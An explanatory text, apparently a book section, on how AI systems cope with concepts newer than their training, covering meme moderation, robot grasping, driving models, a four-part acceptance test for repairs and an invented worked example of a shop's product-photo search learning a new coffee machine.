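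These concepts were new only to the safety training. A generator may be unable to draw a hate symbol invented after its release, which gives some accidental protection, but search could remove it by supplying a reference image. An operator who adds search to a generator should check both the retrieved images and the final image against a current list of harmful symbols. An automatic judge with an old training cutoff could approve both.

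### Moderating new memes

Moderation systems make many mistakes that are unrelated to novelty. *AVMeme Exam* (2026), for example, reports lower accuracy on audio and video memes from before 1980 and from after 2020. Poor coverage in the training data could explain both results.

A better test changes only the age of the examples available to the detector. Jiang, Li and colleagues collected Twitter memes from each quarter of 2025 and tested detectors on 100 memes from each of the last three quarters (*All Changes May Have Invariant Principles*, 2026). One detector, RA-HMD, scored 44.9%, 51.5% and 55.2% with examples from the same quarter as the test memes, but 31.2%, 40.0% and 44.1% with examples from the quarter before.

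Old examples clearly hurt this detector, but something else was probably wrong too. The detector only had to choose between harmful and not harmful, so reversing every answer would have raised its accuracy from 31% to 69%. The loss of 11 to 14 points is therefore a poor estimate of what a working detector would lose in three months.

Jiang and colleagues' own method, RepMD, stores explanations of how people made earlier harmful memes. For each new meme, it retrieves the relevant explanations and gives them to a multimodal language model. With GPT-4o, using the previous quarter's explanations changed accuracy by +5, −1 and −2 points. With 100 memes, all three changes could be due to chance.

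This is a description of what a picture means instead of what it looks like. For instance, some Minecraft players use the game's exploding "Creeper" in place of a weapon to express violence. GPT-4o judged 31 of 50 memes of this type correctly without the explanations and 47 with them. The explanations came from other memes of the same type, so the result doesn't show what happens when a code first appears. For that case, *MemeTrace* (2026) describes an agent that gathers current information about a meme online and checks its reliability before interpreting the meme.

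Jiang and colleagues attributed only 5% of RepMD's remaining mistakes to completely new designs. An operator should check what caused a sample of errors before choosing a repair aimed at new concepts.

### Robots and unfamiliar objects

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and produces a robot's movements. In *VLA^2*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several of these models on a simulated robot arm. They changed only the objects' appearance and names, for example by replacing a wine bottle with a bottle of the Chinese liquor Moutai. OpenVLA had completed 79% and 85% of trials in the two task sets before the changes.

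The table gives average success in the hardest version, grouped by how many unfamiliar items the instruction mentions:

| Model | None (1 task), % | One (5 tasks), % | Two (4 tasks), % |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 96 | 38 | 9 |
| π0 | 98 | 77 | 30 |
| OpenVLA with Zhao and colleagues' repair | 96 | 76 | 71 |

The repair searches the web for pictures of an unfamiliar object, and a language model turns them into a few keywords, such as colour and shape, that help a detector find the object in the camera image. The system then marks the object with a coloured overlay and replaces its name with a familiar one, so that "blue white porcelain bowl" becomes "black bowl". Average success fell from 76% to 51% without the name replacement, and to 65% without web search. The second drop came mostly from the Moutai bottle.

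Calling a porcelain bowl a black bowl is useful here because the arm can grasp both in the same way. In a shop's image search, the same substitution would be the fault that needs fixing. Substituting a familiar name could also be dangerous if the new object is hot or fragile and the familiar one isn't.

Unfamiliar objects don't always cause failures. In *From Intention to Execution* (2025), grasping success depended more on the particular object than on whether it had appeared in training. Robots generally grasped an unfamiliar Coke can more successfully than a familiar carrot. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) also reports that two pretrained models did about as well with new objects as with familiar ones. If a robot drops a new product, the product's shape may be hard to grasp, in which case teaching the model its name won't help.

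### Vehicles and unfamiliar obstacles

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven driving models on 100 pairs of simulated routes. The routes in each pair differ only in the change being tested. Success fell by an average of 22.8% on the changed routes, but many of the changes did not involve new object types.

One scenario does test them, by blocking the lane with unfamiliar obstacles. The four best models scored only 11 to 23 out of 100 on a measure that combines driving quality and success. One of them failed even though the obstacle was plainly visible in its laser scan. Gerstenecker and colleagues don't give scores for this scenario with familiar obstacles, but the same models scored about 56 to 68 on the familiar versions of the wider group of scenarios that require steering around something. The unfamiliar objects therefore probably caused much of the failure.

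Replacing pedestrians with animals reduced performance less. Performance fell by only 7% on average across the group of scenarios that includes this change. Two models detected deer and zebras more reliably than pigs and crocodiles, apparently because a deer's legs look more like a person's.

A car can avoid an object without naming it. For a vehicle, abstention means slowing down or stopping safely, but the tested models tended to keep following the lane when something unfamiliar blocked it. Too much caution is also a risk, as when one model swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that it could have passed safely. A repair for a vehicle must therefore be tested with harmless objects as well as dangerous ones.

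### A four-part acceptance test

Before releasing a repair, the operator should run the whole system, including its detector and any search step, on four sets of cases that were not used in making the repair.

| Set | Contents | What failure means |
|---|---|---|
| New images of the concept | Other people's photos, from different angles and places | The repair memorised its examples, or search can't find the concept |
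| Closest lookalikes | The predecessor, rival products, copies | The repair is too broad and gives old things the new name |
| Old tasks | A random sample of normal work | The repair damaged unrelated abilities, or triggers where it shouldn't |
| Cases for abstention | Unclear photos, other unknown things, questions without a reliable source | The system now guesses where it used to ask |

A repair has to pass all four tests, because a good average can hide a serious failure on one. The operator should set the pass marks before seeing any results, and should also run the old system on the same cases so that the repair isn't blamed for a fault that was already there.

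The sets also have to be large enough. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a driving model that passed safely in four of five runs on a real vehicle after a repair, compared with one of five before. Even if the repair had made no difference, the five safe runs would split at least this favourably by chance about one time in ten. If a model makes no errors in *n* independent cases, its true error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that a dangerous error happens less than 1% of the time therefore takes about 300 cases with no such error.

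The same paper compares the model's driving plans before and after the repair, both in the failing scene and in a paired control scene. Such a control can reveal whether the model has only learned to brake more often.

### A worked case: a new coffee machine

*The shop, the products and all the numbers in this example are invented.*

A shop's app lets customers photograph a product to find it. A frozen contrastive model compares the photo with the names of 5,000 products. If the best match is a coffee machine, the app also puts suitable capsules in the basket.

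On Monday, a manufacturer launches the Brio 5. It looks like the Brio 4, but its water tank is on the left instead of at the back, and it takes different capsules. By Wednesday, 60 customers have typed "Brio 5", which nobody had typed the week before. One group of similar rejected photos now comes from 12 customers a day, up from three.

An employee looks at the group and identifies the machine. The employee then checks 100 recent photos that the app labelled "Brio 4" and finds 40 photos of the Brio 5, all of which the detector had accepted.

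That afternoon, the shop makes the app abstain whenever the best match is the Brio 4. The app shows both machines, asks the customer to choose and adds no capsules. Returning the wrong capsules costs €6 and asking costs about €0.30 in lost sales, so the app should answer by itself only if it is more than 95% likely to be right.

The shop wants a better repair within a week and expects to sell the machine for two years. It can't use an outside search engine because its privacy policy forbids sending customers' photos to one. The next version of the model is eight months away. A description would have to rely on the position of the tank, and contrastive models are poor at matching such details to words. The shop has press photos and a machine in its warehouse, so it decides to train a name for the machine.

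The first attempt uses four press photos of the Brio 5. The second uses warehouse photos of both machines from several angles. It trains a name for each machine and pushes the two names apart. The app also asks the customer if the photo's similarities to the two names are too close, with the required gap chosen on separate photos. The shop tests both versions:

| Test set | Measure | Pass mark | First attempt | Second attempt |
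|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 new photos of the Brio 5 | Named correctly | At least 70% | 91% | 78% |
| 300 photos of the Brio 4 | Called "Brio 5" | At most 2% | 24% | 1% |
| 1,000 photos of other products | Loss of accuracy | At most 1 point | 0.2 points | 0.3 points |
| 200 photos where the app should ask | Answered anyway | At most 5% | 62% | 4% |

The last set contains front views, in which the two machines look identical, and machines that the shop doesn't sell.

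The shop rejects the first attempt, even though it names more Brio 5 photos correctly. Customers send about 40 photos of the Brio 5 for every 60 of the Brio 4. The app would name 36 of the Brio 5 photos correctly but would also label 14 of the Brio 4 photos "Brio 5", so about 28% of its "Brio 5" answers would be wrong. The press photos show the machine from the front, and the app learned to apply the new name to a look that both machines share.

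With the second attempt, about 2% of "Brio 5" answers are wrong. That estimate is based on only three errors among 300 Brio 4 photos, so the true error rate on such photos could be as high as 2.6%. At that rate, just under 5% of "Brio 5" answers would be wrong, which is still within the limit. The opposite mistake needs the same check. The app calls 2% of Brio 5 photos "Brio 4" and names 80% of Brio 4 photos correctly, so less than 2% of its "Brio 4" answers are wrong.

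The shop gives the second version to a tenth of its customers for a week and watches capsule returns. Returns don't rise, so it releases the repair to everyone and turns automatic capsules back on for these two machines. It keeps the four test sets, because the learned names work only with the current encoder. When the new model arrives eight months later, the shop tests whether the model can tell the machines apart by their ordinary names, and trains new names only if it can't.
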